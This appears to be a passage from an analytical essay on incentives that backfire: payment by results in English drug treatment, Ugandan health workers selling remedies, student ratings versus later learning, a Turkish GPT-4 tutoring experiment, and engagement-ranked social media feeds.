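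The scheme had no clear effect on deaths, crime or housing problems. Deaths from drug poisoning fell from 1.7 to 1.4 per thousand person-years in the pilot areas and rose from 1.35 to 1.5 elsewhere. But only 15 of these deaths occurred in the pilot areas during the scheme, too few to rule out either a large benefit or some harm. Recorded thefts and similar offences rose everywhere. After adjusting for the kinds of clients treated, Jones and colleagues found a slightly smaller rise in the pilot areas, but the difference could be due to chance.

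In the areas that paid by results, clients completed treatment less often. The share of new clients who completed treatment within six months and then did not return for a year also fell, from 20 to 14 percent. In the University of Manchester's *‘Payment by results’ for drug misuse treatment gets mixed reception* (2017), Jones called the findings "something of a mixed bag". That is fair as a count of outcomes, but completion was among the results that the areas paid most for.

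### An extra interview before treatment

Services earned more for clients with more severe problems, so a service could profit by exaggerating a client's difficulties. It could also profit by picking the people most likely to recover. To prevent both, the pilot introduced a separate assessment, in which an assessor interviewed each new client, scored the difficulty of the case and set the payment. In five areas the assessors could be independent of the services. In the others, the services assessed clients themselves and the payers audited the results.

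The independent assessment added an appointment that people could miss. A manager in one area knew of 800 people whom assessors had judged to need help reducing the harm from their drug use, but only two or three came on the service's opening day. People were dropping out between the assessors' office and the service, which were a short distance apart. The service then moved the assessors into its own drop-in centre so that someone could meet clients straight after their assessment.

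Practitioners in five areas also regretted losing the first meeting, when they would normally begin to win a client's trust. The commentator Russell Webster, in *The payment by results drug recovery pilots failed*, considers this the scheme's basic flaw. He writes that most new clients first met a bureaucrat who wanted to set a price, rather than a skilled worker who could motivate them. Clients did not always tell the assessor everything, and services usually repeated much of the assessment.

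People who leave at this step are responding to the payment scheme, even if every service behaves honestly, because without the reward there would have been no need for an independent price-setter. The effect was probably modest. Only about 3 more in every hundred drug clients waited over three weeks, while completions fell by 7 to 11 in a hundred. Among alcohol clients in the pilot areas, long waits fell from 11 to 8 percent, but completions still fell. The lost first meeting may have mattered more than the delay, but the treatment records cannot show that.

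The safeguard may not have been worth the cost. A manager in one area put it at about half a million pounds a year, against treatment contracts worth roughly two million. None of the areas that let services do their own assessments reported gaming, and across the pilot the clients became harder to treat.

### Holding clients back until relapse seemed less likely

Services may also have put off discharging people who seemed likely to relapse. The payment for clients who stayed out of treatment was meant to stop services from discharging people too soon just to collect the completion payment, but it could also make services too cautious. Among clients who completed treatment within six months, the share who came back within a year fell from 18 to 10 percent, as one would expect if services discharged only clients who were unlikely to relapse.

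A simple calculation shows when waiting would pay. Suppose a service earns *C* when a client completes treatment and *N* if the client then stays away, and that the chance of a return is *r*. The expected payment for discharging the client now is

C + (1 − r) × N

Waiting may lower *r*, but the client may drop out in the meantime, with probability *d*, and the service then earns nothing. With equal payments of £500 and the return rates above, discharging the client now earns the service £910 on average, and waiting earns (1 − *d*) × £950. The service loses money by waiting if more than about 4 percent of clients drop out during the delay. If the payer paid only for clients who both completed treatment and stayed away, that threshold would be about 9 percent. Many clients leave treatment early, so delay would make financial sense mainly for those at high risk of relapse. A cautious clinician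 might also keep these clients longer for their own good.

The records fit this explanation better for alcohol than for drugs. Compared with the trend elsewhere, about half of the shortfall in alcohol completions is matched in the table by extra people still in treatment after a year. For drug clients, about three quarters of the shortfall is matched by extra unplanned exits. Donmall and colleagues had heard anecdotes of delayed discharge, but they noted that the number of drug clients still in treatment at twelve months had not clearly risen.

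Delayed discharge is provider behaviour, but it can produce a recipient response if the client gets tired of waiting and leaves. The lower return rate may also have other causes. Services in several areas offered more support after treatment, which probably helped some people stay off drugs. One manager moved clients who had stopped using drugs from formal treatment to recovery support, partly so that the service would be paid. An official also admitted that the payment targets had unintentionally made it harder for people who relapsed to return to treatment, and those who stayed away would count as successes on the measure of not returning.

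### Clients who felt money was behind their treatment

The interviews give the best evidence that clients saw a motive behind their treatment. In one area, a man on a substitute prescription said staff were making people "reduce, reduce, reduce". He did not blame the staff, but sensed that the government was pressuring them and that money was involved. In another area, a client who had been stable on medication for over ten years said the service had cut his dose despite promising not to. His worker had told him the reason was money.

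A client who hears this has reason to wonder whether a lower dose is meant to help him or the service. He may stop confiding in staff or stop coming. But other clients welcomed the change. One said a doctor used to simply renew the prescription, while staff now asked what worried him about taking less.

The clients who complained also seem to be different from those whose completion rate fell. The clients who objected most were on substitute prescriptions, often for years, and staff said that older clients saw no prospect of abstinence. The completion rate fell among people in their first year of treatment but did not clearly change among those who had stayed longer. A worker in one area said that newcomers who wanted to recover had no problem with the emphasis on abstinence.

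Pressure may still have driven some new clients away. The increase in people declining to continue is consistent with that, but the records do not include their reasons, and the interviews do not show how many left because of pressure. The interviews also cannot separate the effect of the payment from that of the 2010 drug strategy, which encouraged the same shift towards abstinence throughout England. In at least three pilot areas, people said their services had begun to focus on recovery before either the strategy or the pilot.

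The scheme could also drive clients away by making the service worse. Practitioners in four areas reported more stress, and at least three areas lost experienced staff. Workers complained that collecting evidence for payments took time away from clients. One senior manager said the service was trying to maximise its income instead of asking what clients needed. If new clients met hurried or unfamiliar staff, some would have left for that reason, whether or not they knew how the service was paid.

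### Volunteer areas and reorganised services

The pilot areas had applied to take part and were not chosen at random. Areas that volunteer may have unusually ambitious officials or unusually poor services, and either could affect the results. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the pilot areas with areas that had applied but were not selected. The estimated effect on completion was the same, so volunteering alone probably does not explain it.

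Reorganisation is harder to rule out as a cause of the lower completion rate. Five of the eight areas put their services out to tender before the pilot, and some changed providers. In one area, the number of organisations fell from five to one. Staff who have to reapply for their jobs or learn a new system may give worse care for a while under any form of payment. Restricting the analysis to the second year did not change the result for completion, so a brief disruption is an unlikely cause, but the reorganisation could still have done lasting harm.

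Completions in the pilot areas were already falling before the scheme began, and they fell faster in its first year. A difference-in-differences estimate of the payment's effect can then include part of a decline that would have continued anyway. Completions recovered slightly in the second year but stayed below their old level.

The evaluators could not tell which contract design did the damage, because eight areas were too few to compare designs as different as a 10 percent reward and payment entirely by results. One area suspended payment by results within a year, after its completions had dropped sharply and its providers faced losing at least half of their potential income. The comparison areas also had some payment by results. Russell Webster cites a February 2015 survey in which 12 percent of services outside the pilot reported being on similar contracts. If many already had them during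 the pilot, the studies may have underestimated the effect.

Another problem was that the contracts made providers' income depend partly on luck. One area had only 230 people in treatment, so a few relapses could noticeably change its results. An official involved in the policy concluded that local figures varied so much by chance that no one could tell from them whether a provider was doing a good job. A service could lose income because some of its clients lost their homes or jobs, which it had little power to prevent.

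### Hospital admissions after the pilot

In a 2021 study, Mason and colleagues compared hospital records from the eight pilot areas with those from 141 others. They estimated that the pilot areas had 3,352 extra drug-related emergency admissions, which cost about £2.1 million, according to Calder's commentary on the study, *The implications of pay-for-performance models of addiction treatment funding*, published by the Society for the Study of Addiction. The proposed explanation is that the scheme made treatment harder to enter, so more people ended up in hospital.

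Calder thinks this chain of causes is too long to rely on. Areas that adopted the scheme might also have cut other services for drug users, and eight areas are too few to separate the effect of the payment from that of other local changes. The official evaluation gives the finding some support. Hospital admissions for drug-related mental and behavioural problems rose about 15 percent more in the pilot areas than elsewhere, though admissions for overdoses did not clearly change. The evidence for a link through access to treatment is weaker, because nearly all the clients who did not start treatment after an assessment came from one area.

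Treatment costs per drug client also rose by 13 to 14 percent relative to other areas. Even so, seven of the eight areas planned to keep some form of payment by results after the pilot, though only one intended to make the whole contract depend on it. They planned to stop paying for reductions in offending, to check for returning clients after six months instead of twelve, and to reward more of the work services do themselves.

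## Ugandan health workers who sold a remedy and visited fewer homes

In an experiment in Uganda, some village health workers sold a treatment for child diarrhoea door to door and kept the profit, while others gave it away. The sellers visited far fewer homes. Wagner, Asiimwe and Levine (2020), in *When Financial Incentives Backfire*, explain that a client who thinks the helper is motivated by money can leave, but one who is also the helper's neighbour can make the job unpleasant, and the helper may then do less of it.

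### The same round, with and without a price

The treatment consisted of zinc tablets and oral rehydration salts, a powder that parents mix with water to replace the fluid and salts a child loses through diarrhoea. Oral rehydration salts could prevent nearly all deaths from diarrhoea, but Ugandan families use them in fewer than half of cases. The health workers, who were part of a programme run by the development organisation BRAC, live in the villages they serve and have no formal medical training. They normally earn money by selling their neighbours health products that they buy cheaply from BRAC. BRAC asks them to visit every household once a month, but most visit fewer than half.

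The researchers randomly divided 118 villages, each with one worker, into four groups. In 30 villages, the worker was to visit every household with a child under five and leave two free packets of salts and ten free zinc tablets per child before anyone fell ill. In 29 villages, the worker was to make the same visits but offer the treatment at the market price, $0.15 for a packet of salts and $0.30 for the zinc. In another 29, the worker handed out vouchers that parents could exchange for free treatment at the worker's home, about ten minutes' walk away. The remaining 30 workers carried on as usual.

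Both the workers who sold the remedy and those who gave it away were paid. Wagner, Asiimwe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of price and convenience in use of oral rehydration salts*, report that all the workers they trained received about $6 at the training session, another $6 afterwards, and enough free stock for every young child in the village. The sellers could also earn money from sales.

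### Visits and treated children

About four weeks later, interviewers surveyed 7,949 caretakers and recorded 2,363 recent cases of diarrhoea. The figures below come from the 2019 article. The first row covers only caretakers whose child had recently been ill, and the next three cover all caretakers.

| | Usual practice | Home sales | Vouchers | Free delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker visited the home in the past four weeks | 24% | 36% | 55% | 61% |
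| Household received a free delivery | 3% | 10% | 18% | 61% |
| Household received an offer to buy at home | 8% | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| Household obtained salts in the past four weeks | 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| Cases of diarrhoea treated with salts | 56% | 64% | 74% | 77% |

Workers who gave the treatment away reached about 70 percent more homes than those who sold it, even though two of the 30 workers in the free-delivery group had quit and BRAC had not replaced them. Caretakers may remember a visit better if the worker left something in the house, which would exaggerate the gap. But the sellers said they had skipped homes, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

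Fewer children got the remedy where workers sold it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, free delivery raised the share of cases treated with salts by 12 percentage points compared with home sales (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 18). Parents also gave salts sooner under free delivery, starting on the first day of illness in 39 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent under home sales. These figures rely on parents' reports, and the trial did not measure deaths.

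Whether selling backfired depends on the comparison. It led to fewer visits and less treatment than free delivery, but more visits and probably more treatment than BRAC's usual practice, which also relied on selling. The sellers in the experiment got their stock free, so they made a larger profit on each packet, but they also had training and instructions to visit everyone. Any of these could explain the improvement over usual practice.

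Selling also has evidence in its favour. *The cost-effectiveness of community health workers delivering free diarrhoea treatment* (Wagner, Zutshi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier trial in which child mortality was 27 percent lower in villages with health workers of this kind than in villages without them. According to IPA's *An Entrepreneurial Model of Community Health Delivery in Uganda*, the trial's findings helped Living Goods, another organisation that uses the model, expand its programme to nearly five million people. IPA is a research organisation that receives financial support from the founder of Living Goods. A village may well be better off with a worker who sells the remedy than with no worker, and better off still if the same worker gives it away.

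Free delivery cost BRAC $281 a month across 30 villages, compared with $84 for home sales. But households spent much less on clinics, transport and other treatment when delivery was free. Once Wagner and colleagues included those costs and the workers' time, free delivery was cheaper overall, at $1,213 compared with $1,937.

### How a neighbour's opinion could outweigh the profit

A worker deciding whether to knock on a door might weigh three things:

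gain from a visit = (chance of a sale × profit) + social reward − cost of time

The social reward is positive if the household thanks the worker and thinks better of them, and negative if the visit is awkward or the household resents being asked for money. The proposed explanation is that this reward was positive for workers who gave the remedy away and negative for those who sold it, so households' attitudes became part of the worker's total reward.

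A seller earned $0.60 on a full course for one child. A sales visit took about 16 minutes, worth roughly $0.07 at the average wage for Ugandan women in paid work. If one household in four bought a course, the average visit would earn $0.15, or $0.08 after subtracting the value of the seller's time. A worker who would pay more than $0.08 to avoid the embarrassment would then stay at home.

Workers who gave the remedy away earned nothing from sales, so they needed another reason to visit homes. Gratitude may have been enough, but the flat fee could have helped too. Workers heard that they would get the second $6 after carrying out their instructions, and some may have believed it depended on finishing the round. A village had about 88 households with young children, so $6 came to about seven cents per home, which roughly covered the time spent there.

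### What the workers said

The evidence for a social penalty comes mainly from conversations with workers after the trial. Wagner and colleagues write that it suggests "selling had a social penalty whereas free distribution was socially rewarding." Sellers said they found sales visits unpleasant and avoided homes where they expected a refusal. Workers who gave the remedy away liked the work because it raised their status in the village.

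This is weak evidence about what the neighbours thought. The 2019 article summarises the conversations in a few sentences, without reporting how many workers held each view or whether households thought less of a worker who sold. A worker may dread a refusal even if the neighbour holds no grudge, and a worker asked about skipped visits may find it easier to admit embarrassment than lack of interest.

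A simpler explanation is that the sellers cared only about money and skipped households they didn't expect to buy, since they would earn nothing there. Workers who gave the salts away had no such reason to skip anyone. The sellers may also have waited for customers. Before the trial, almost all caretakers who used the salts had fetched them after a child fell ill, so sellers who could keep unsold stock could expect some of these caretakers to come to them. In this explanation, everyone behaves like the simple utility maximiser, and the neighbours affect the sellers' visits only by refusing a price they don't want to pay.

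That explanation does not account for the free deliveries in villages where workers were supposed to sell. There, 10 percent of households said they had received one, compared with 3 percent under usual practice. Some sellers apparently gave away treatment they could have sold. A few may have misunderstood their instructions, but Wagner and colleagues also heard informally that workers gained social rewards by giving it away.

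Even then, the reward may not have come from the neighbours. Wagner, Asiimwe and colleagues suggest in their short account of the trial, *Increasing Use of ORS and Zinc to Treat Child Diarrhea in Uganda*, that many workers "respond more to the opportunity to help their neighbors" than to a modest profit. Someone who enjoys helping would prefer giving the remedy away to selling it, even if nobody noticed.

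The experiment rules out one common effect of pay, changing who takes the job, because BRAC's workers had joined before the researchers decided who would sell. In *How workers respond to social rewards*, Chowdhury, McKague and Krause mention another Ugandan experiment in which offers of higher pay attracted less socially motivated applicants and led more people to drop out. Selling was already part of the BRAC workers' job, so they might have been expected to mind it less than most people.

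### Pay, price and the meaning of a visit

Selling the remedy differed from giving it away in three ways: the worker had a financial reason to visit, the household had to pay, and the visit became a sales call instead of a favour. The results show the combined effect of these differences. *When Financial Incentives Backfire* attributes that effect to the worker's financial incentive, but the trial had no group in which workers earned more for each visit while households still got the remedy free.

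The price could have reduced treatment without affecting the workers. Wagner, Asiimwe and colleagues (2017) note in their research plan, *Working With Community Health Workers to Increase Use of ORS and Zinc*, that the salts prevent dehydration but don't make the diarrhoea stop sooner, so parents may not see what they are paying for. A full course also cost more than the average woman earned in two hours. Households readily took the salts when they were free, so they showed little sign of the suspicion of low prices that may have kept Congolese patients away. Nearly all the households had already heard of the product.

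A cleaner trial would make the remedy free everywhere. Half of the workers would receive a flat monthly fee and the other half a payment per home visited, set so that both groups earned about the same on average. Interviewers would count visits by asking households, since workers paid per visit would have a reason to report false ones. If those workers still visited fewer homes than the others, the incentive itself would be the cause. If they visited more, the drop in visits in the original experiment probably came from the price or from the act of selling.

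To help explain the result, the researchers could have workers in some villages charge the market price but hand the money to BRAC and receive a flat fee. If these workers avoided sales visits as much as those who kept the profit, the likely cause would be the discomfort of asking for money or being refused, not neighbours' disapproval of profit. The researchers could also tell households in half of the pay-per-visit villages how their worker was paid. If those households became less welcoming, or their workers made fewer visits, that would be direct evidence of a social penalty on paid helpers.

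### Paying neighbours without a sale at the door

Other programmes pay health workers from an organisation's budget. In 2018, Living Goods began paying its workers for results such as home visits and treatment of sick children, and it added a fixed stipend during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Effects of financial compensation structures on community health worker performance* (Okech, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) compared several mixtures of stipend and performance pay over nine months in five Ugandan districts. Total pay was about $20 a month in each district. Two districts split it equally between stipend and performance, and one of these served as the comparison. In the other three, performance determined none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the pay.

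According to the abstract, performance pay should be moderate, between 30 and 50 percent of total pay. That share reportedly improved household coverage, follow-up of children who had missed vaccinations, and referrals, while workers stayed motivated. The 70 percent share brought larger gains but also more stress and departures. With only a stipend, workers had security but coverage was lower.

The detailed results give that recommendation much less support. Relative to the comparison district, the share of households visited did not clearly rise under any mixture, and it fell by about three percentage points in the other district with an equal split. The share of young children with up-to-date vaccinations rose by eight points in that district but fell by 12 points in the district with 30 percent performance pay. The clearest evidence for some performance pay is family planning coverage,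 which rose by about six points in the 30 percent district and fell by 13 points under the pure stipend.

With only one district for each mixture, even these differences may have little to do with pay. The two districts with an equal split saw their vaccination rates move apart by eight points. A local vaccination drive, a shortage of supplies or a better supervisor could produce a gap of that size anywhere in the study.

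The paper is also Living Goods' assessment of its own programme, with nine authors from the organisation and one from the Ugandan health ministry. Okech and colleagues do acknowledge several problems, including the risk that workers would falsify data when much of their pay depended on those data.

The study shows that people will do paid health work among their neighbours for months. At least 95 percent of workers in most of the groups were still active after six months. The workers valued supervision and recognition as well as income, and one said, "It's not just about the money." But every group was paid, so the study cannot show whether neighbours trust a paid worker less than a volunteer. Living Goods' workers also sold health products when Wagner and colleagues wrote their 2017 plan, but Okech and colleagues do not discuss how sales affected the visits.

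An experiment in Sierra Leone gives better evidence that money can increase visits. In *Financial Incentives in Multi-layered Organizations*, Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2022) found that incentives in a large public health organisation increased completed health visits most when frontline workers and their supervisors shared them equally. The increase was 61 percent larger than when only the worker or only the supervisor got the money. Sharing also improved health outcomes.

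## Students whose scores or ratings rose while their learning fell

In the Congolese and English schemes, the payers' figures got worse, so officials could see that something had gone wrong. A school or university may get no such warning, because its students can earn high marks in one course, or praise its teacher, and still be badly prepared for the next. Researchers have compared early results with later learning among cadets taking calculus at the US Air Force Academy and among Turkish teenagers practising mathematics with an AI chatbot.

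No professor in these studies earned a bonus for high marks or good ratings, and nobody rewarded the chatbots for correct answers. The studies show which professors or software a payer would choose based on the early measure. Much of a reward's effect comes from this kind of selection. A university that promotes its best-rated lecturers keeps more of them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reward would also give professors a reason to change how they teach, but the studies cannot show how much they would change.

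### Random classes and a shared exam

At most universities students choose their lecturers, so a lecturer may get good results simply because good students chose the class. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by using the records of 10,534 students at the Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to classes of about 20 in its compulsory courses. All professors of a course follow the same syllabus and give the same exam at the same time.

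The rules for introductory calculus were stricter still. Professors could not set their own quizzes or assignments, and they divided the exam marking by question, so one professor marked question 1 for every student and another marked question 2. A lenient professor therefore had little chance to inflate their own students' marks.

Whatever their major, cadets then had to take further courses that build on calculus, including Calculus II, physics, statistics and aeronautics. Even a student whom a bad professor had put off mathematics could not avoid them. Students could still leave the academy, but Carrell and West found no clear link between a professor's rank or experience and a student's chance of dropping out.

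They used these records to estimate each professor's value added, meaning the part of students' results that a statistical model attributes to the teacher. In simplified form, the model has two equations:

calculus score = student's background + λ₁ + class effect + chance

later score = student's background + λ₂ + later professor's effect + class effects + chance

λ₁ is the calculus professor's effect on the calculus score, and λ₂ is the same professor's effect on scores in the later courses. If a professor's students regularly do better in calculus than their admission scores predict, but then do worse than predicted in physics and engineering, that professor has a high λ₁ and a low λ₂. Most professors taught several classes, which helps distinguish a good professor from one lucky class. As a check, Carrell and West tested whether the later professors affected the earlier calculus scores,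 which should be impossible, and found no effect.

A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average at raising scores, either in calculus or in the later courses, raised those scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. In calculus, that is about 0.6 percent of the points.

### The professors whom students rated highly

A cautious reading is that a professor's success in calculus predicted little about how the students would do later. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by each kind of value added, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.68, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. This number makes the conflict look more certain than it is, because it compares estimates that the model has already smoothed. The model's direct estimate implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error wide enough to include a strong positive relationship.

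Student ratings were more clearly misleading. Professors with higher ratings tended to have higher value added in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but lower value added in the later courses (−0.31). The pattern held for all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, including one that asked students how much they had learned, though the link with later courses was only marginally significant for three of the six. The calculus professor with the worst effect on later courses had the sixth-best ratings and the seventh-best value added in calculus.

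A university that promoted professors based on their ratings would therefore have kept slightly more of those whose students struggled later. The loss per student would be small. By a rough calculation, a professor rated one standard deviation above average would be about 0.3 standard deviations below average in later value added, and students would lose around 0.2 percent of the points in a later course as a result. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called ratings poor predictors of later achievement, a milder conclusion than the one from calculus alone.

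Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. Students of professors with more than three years' experience scored lower in calculus but higher in later courses. Every professor saw the exam in advance, so the newer ones may have kept closely to what it tested while the experienced ones taught more broadly. Students who found calculus easy may have formed poor study habits or a false idea of their own ability. Or the experienced professors may have taught no better, and their students may have worked harder later because their calculus marks had disappointed them.

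### Milan, Annapolis and Phoenix

Researchers at Bocconi, a private university in Milan, independently carried out a similar study. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) followed students who started in 1998, when the university randomly assigned each student to a new class for every compulsory course. They measured teachers' effectiveness by their students' marks in later courses. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective by this measure received overall student ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the current course's exam got better ratings, but teachers marked their own classes, so some of those good marks may reflect lenient marking.

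Students at Bocconi filled in the rating forms before they sat the exam, so they were not thanking teachers for marks they had already received. They also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the forms asked about the whole course. Braga and colleagues infer that students partly rate how pleasant the experience has been, including how hard they had to work. Their model of a student's mark is

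mark = μ × h(e) + (1 − μ) × x

where μ is the share of real teaching in the course, e is the student's effort, and h(e) is the mark that effort earns under real teaching. The last term, x, is the mark that a student gets from rehearsing exam questions, which the model assumes takes no effort. If μ is close to zero, everyone gets about the same mark without much work. If μ is close to one, students have to work for their marks, and those who find studying hardest have the most reason to resent the teacher.

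The model predicts that able students will be less inclined to punish demanding teachers. Consistent with this, ratings matched later results better in classes with more students who had done well in the admission test. Braga and colleagues also tested whether students of bad teachers work harder later. When they took students' earlier marks into account, their estimates of which teachers were effective changed little.

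In some courses at the US Naval Academy, the instructor decides the overall course grade, but other staff mark a common final exam. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, used this arrangement to separate the effects of teaching from those of easy grading. Instructors who raised exam scores also improved their students' results in the next course, contrary to what Carrell and West found. Instructors who gave easy grades harmed later results, and the harm was about three quarters larger in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. The researchers think easy grades mislead students about how much work a subject needs.

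Insler and colleagues also collected reviews from RateMyProfessors, a website where students rate how good and how difficult an instructor is. About half of the instructors had reviews, written by students who chose to post them. Students of instructors with higher overall ratings did worse later. But among instructors rated equally difficult, students of the higher-rated ones did slightly better, and having a more difficult instructor helped about four times as much. Students seem to have recognised some real qualities in their teachers, but the overall rating hid this because students also liked easy courses.

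The clearest failure to replicate comes from the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit institution whose students were 35 years old on average. In Education Next's *Measuring Up*, Pieter De Vlieger, Brian Jacob and Kevin Stange (2017) compared more than 2,000 instructors of a basic algebra course. Instructors who raised grades in that course also tended to raise them in the next one, with a correlation of 0.60. Students' ratings of instructors were correlated with current grades but only weakly related to later performance. Only 37 percent of students returned a rating form. The university did not assign students to face-to-face classes at random, though the researchers found few signs that better students sought out particular instructors.

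| Institution | Early scores and later results | Student ratings and later results |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Academy (Carrell and West) | Negative, but uncertain | Negative |
| Bocconi (Braga and colleagues) | Negative | Negative |
| Naval Academy (Insler and colleagues) | Positive for exam scores, negative for easy grades | Negative unless difficulty is taken into account |
| University of Phoenix (Education Next) | Positive | Weak |

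Ratings were a poor guide to later learning at all four institutions, so a university that rewards them is unlikely to get better-prepared students and may get worse-prepared ones. Exam scores are harder to judge, but rewarding them probably works better when teachers cannot coach students on the specific questions. Carrell and West support a proposal by Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to pay teachers based on their students' results on tests made up entirely of new questions. However, the four studies differ in many ways, so whether teachers saw the exam in advance may not explain why the results conflict.

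### A chatbot in Turkish mathematics classes

With professors, researchers have to infer from later marks how much work the students did. An experiment with AI gives more direct evidence of the cause, because the researchers decided what kind of help each student could get. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes the experiment, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty ordinary classes in grades nine to eleven, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

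Some students practised without AI. Others had a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and would answer whatever they asked. A third group's chatbot ran on the same model, but the researchers had instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI. The results below, from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, are relative to the students who practised without AI.

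| | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% more | About the same |

The percentages are relative, so if students without AI scored 60 out of 100 on the exam, those who had used the plain chatbot would score about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought these students were well ahead.

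A payer who rewarded practice scores would have chosen either chatbot over no AI, and so might have bought the plain one and lowered exam scores. Offered both chatbots, the same payer would have chosen the one with safeguards, which did no harm. Practice scores were a misleading guide to whether to use AI, though they happened to rank the two chatbots correctly. They might not favor the better design if a developer tried many and kept whichever scored best. A chatbot that always gave students the correct answer would produce nearly perfect practice sheets and presumably teach them very little.

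An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, concludes that students tried to use the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice, and that those who succeeded did worse on their own. Comparing students by how they used the chatbot is weaker evidence than comparing the randomised groups, since struggling students may have relied on it most. But the randomised results fit the same explanation. Both groups had the same underlying model, and the harm largely disappeared in the group whose chatbot did not hand over answers.

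Students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. Teachers made the opposite mistake and tended to dismiss AI's advantages. A developer that trained a tutor on students' approval would therefore be relying on people who could not tell that their learning had suffered.

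### How help can replace practice

Practice scores can rise while learning falls. Suppose a student working alone would solve ten problems, but with a plain chatbot solves seven and copies the answers to eight more. The practice sheet then has fifteen correct answers, 50 percent more than before, but the student has done 30 percent less of the work that builds skill. In general, the practice score rises with every copied answer if each one replaces less than one answer the student would have found alone, and practice falls whenever copying replaces any of the student's own work.

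This is a recipient response, because the harm depends on what students do with the help. A student who tried each problem alone and used the chatbot only to check the result might learn more than a student without one. Many teenagers with a worksheet to finish will not do this, and they need not be foolish. The effort of solving a problem is immediate, the exam comes later, and a finished worksheet feels like progress. A simple utility maximiser would know how much learning they lose by copying each answer, and would copy only when the time saved mattered more to them. The students' excessive optimism suggests that they did not know how much they were losing.

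The same explanation could apply to the calculus classes. A professor who drills exam questions might make the course easier, so that students do less independent work but feel they have learned a lot and rate the professor highly. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Bocconi's ratings and the Naval Academy reviews suggest that students dislike demanding teachers, but none of these studies directly measured how much work the students did. Students at the academies also could not choose their teachers, while the Turkish students could decide how often to ask for an answer.

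Whether an exam without AI is the right test depends on what the school wants its pupils to learn. A school that teaches algebra usually wants them to be able to do algebra. Bastani and colleagues also point out that people often have to check what an AI system produces, which is difficult for someone who never learned the mathematics. The case for testing without AI is weaker for skills that machines perform reliably, because people will have AI at work, and nobody judges an accountant by how well they add up in their head. If the school's target were good work with AI at hand, the 48 percent gain in practice would count as a success.

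Another possible explanation for the exam results is that students who had grown used to the chatbot were unsettled by losing it, and would have recovered after a few sessions without it. The experiment was too short to rule this out. But students with the safeguarded tutor also lost their help at the exam, and they did about as well as students who had never had AI help. Getting used to AI is therefore unlikely to explain the fall by itself.

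### What the safeguards did not gain

The tutor with safeguards prevented nearly all the harm but produced no clear benefit on the exam. Its students solved more than twice as many practice problems correctly as students without AI. If each extra correct answer had meant as much learning as one found alone, they should have done much better on the exam too. The hints may have supplied the most instructive step, such as choosing a method, and left students only the calculation. Students may also have already had enough practice with the methods in the extra problems. A payer who rewarded practice scores would have paid generously for an improvement that did not last until the exam.

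Other research suggests that help from AI can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people working on algebra or statistics hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without hints. The difference in learning between the two groups that got hints was not significant, so the study does not show that ChatGPT's hints were better than the tutors'. Those two groups also spent about the same time on the work.

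ChatGPT had a narrower job in that experiment than in Turkey. It wrote the help for an educational program, which is slow work for human authors, whereas students in Turkey could ask it to do the problem for them. The two experiments therefore do not contradict each other, because a machine that writes good hints can still do harm when students can keep asking it until they get the answer.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for disadvantaged students that placed tighter limits on the AI. The programme forbade it to supply answers, had it direct students towards strategy and reflection, and set rules for when to involve a human. The paper concludes that AI with such limits can help students manage their own learning. This is encouraging, but students who plan and monitor their work better may not score higher on an exam. The Turkish results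 are a reason to check, since students there who did far better in practice gained nothing on the exam.

A more capable model may not solve the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of older and newer versions of ChatGPT, even though the newer versions do better on reasoning tests. The paper suggests that the teaching tasks rarely needed the extra ability. It also found no clear differences by subject, length of use or type of learning task. However, a meta-analysis can easily miss real differences when the studies vary a lot, so any of these factors may still matter.

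Greater accuracy could even make a chatbot tutor worse for learning. A student who has caught the chatbot in a few mistakes has a reason to check its working, and checking is a form of practice. If the answers are always right, copying them becomes the quickest way to finish the worksheet. Whether students would then learn less depends on how the tutor responds when they ask for the solution, and a developer who judges the tutor only by students' worksheets has no reason to make it refuse.

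## Social media feeds ranked by what users click

Large social media platforms mostly choose what to show a user based on a detailed record of what that user clicked, watched and replied to. The company is the payer, the ranking algorithm is the provider, and the measure is engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and similar behaviour. The company rarely knows whether an evening of scrolling did a user any good, because it has no test like the exam a school can set to find out what a chatbot did for its pupils.

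### From predictions to a ranked feed

When a user opens the app, the algorithm collects posts it could show and predicts how likely this user is to react to each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of reaction in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. An engagement ranking gives each type of reaction a weight and adds up the results:

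score = w₁ × chance of a like + w₂ × chance of a reply + w₃ × chance of a long look + …

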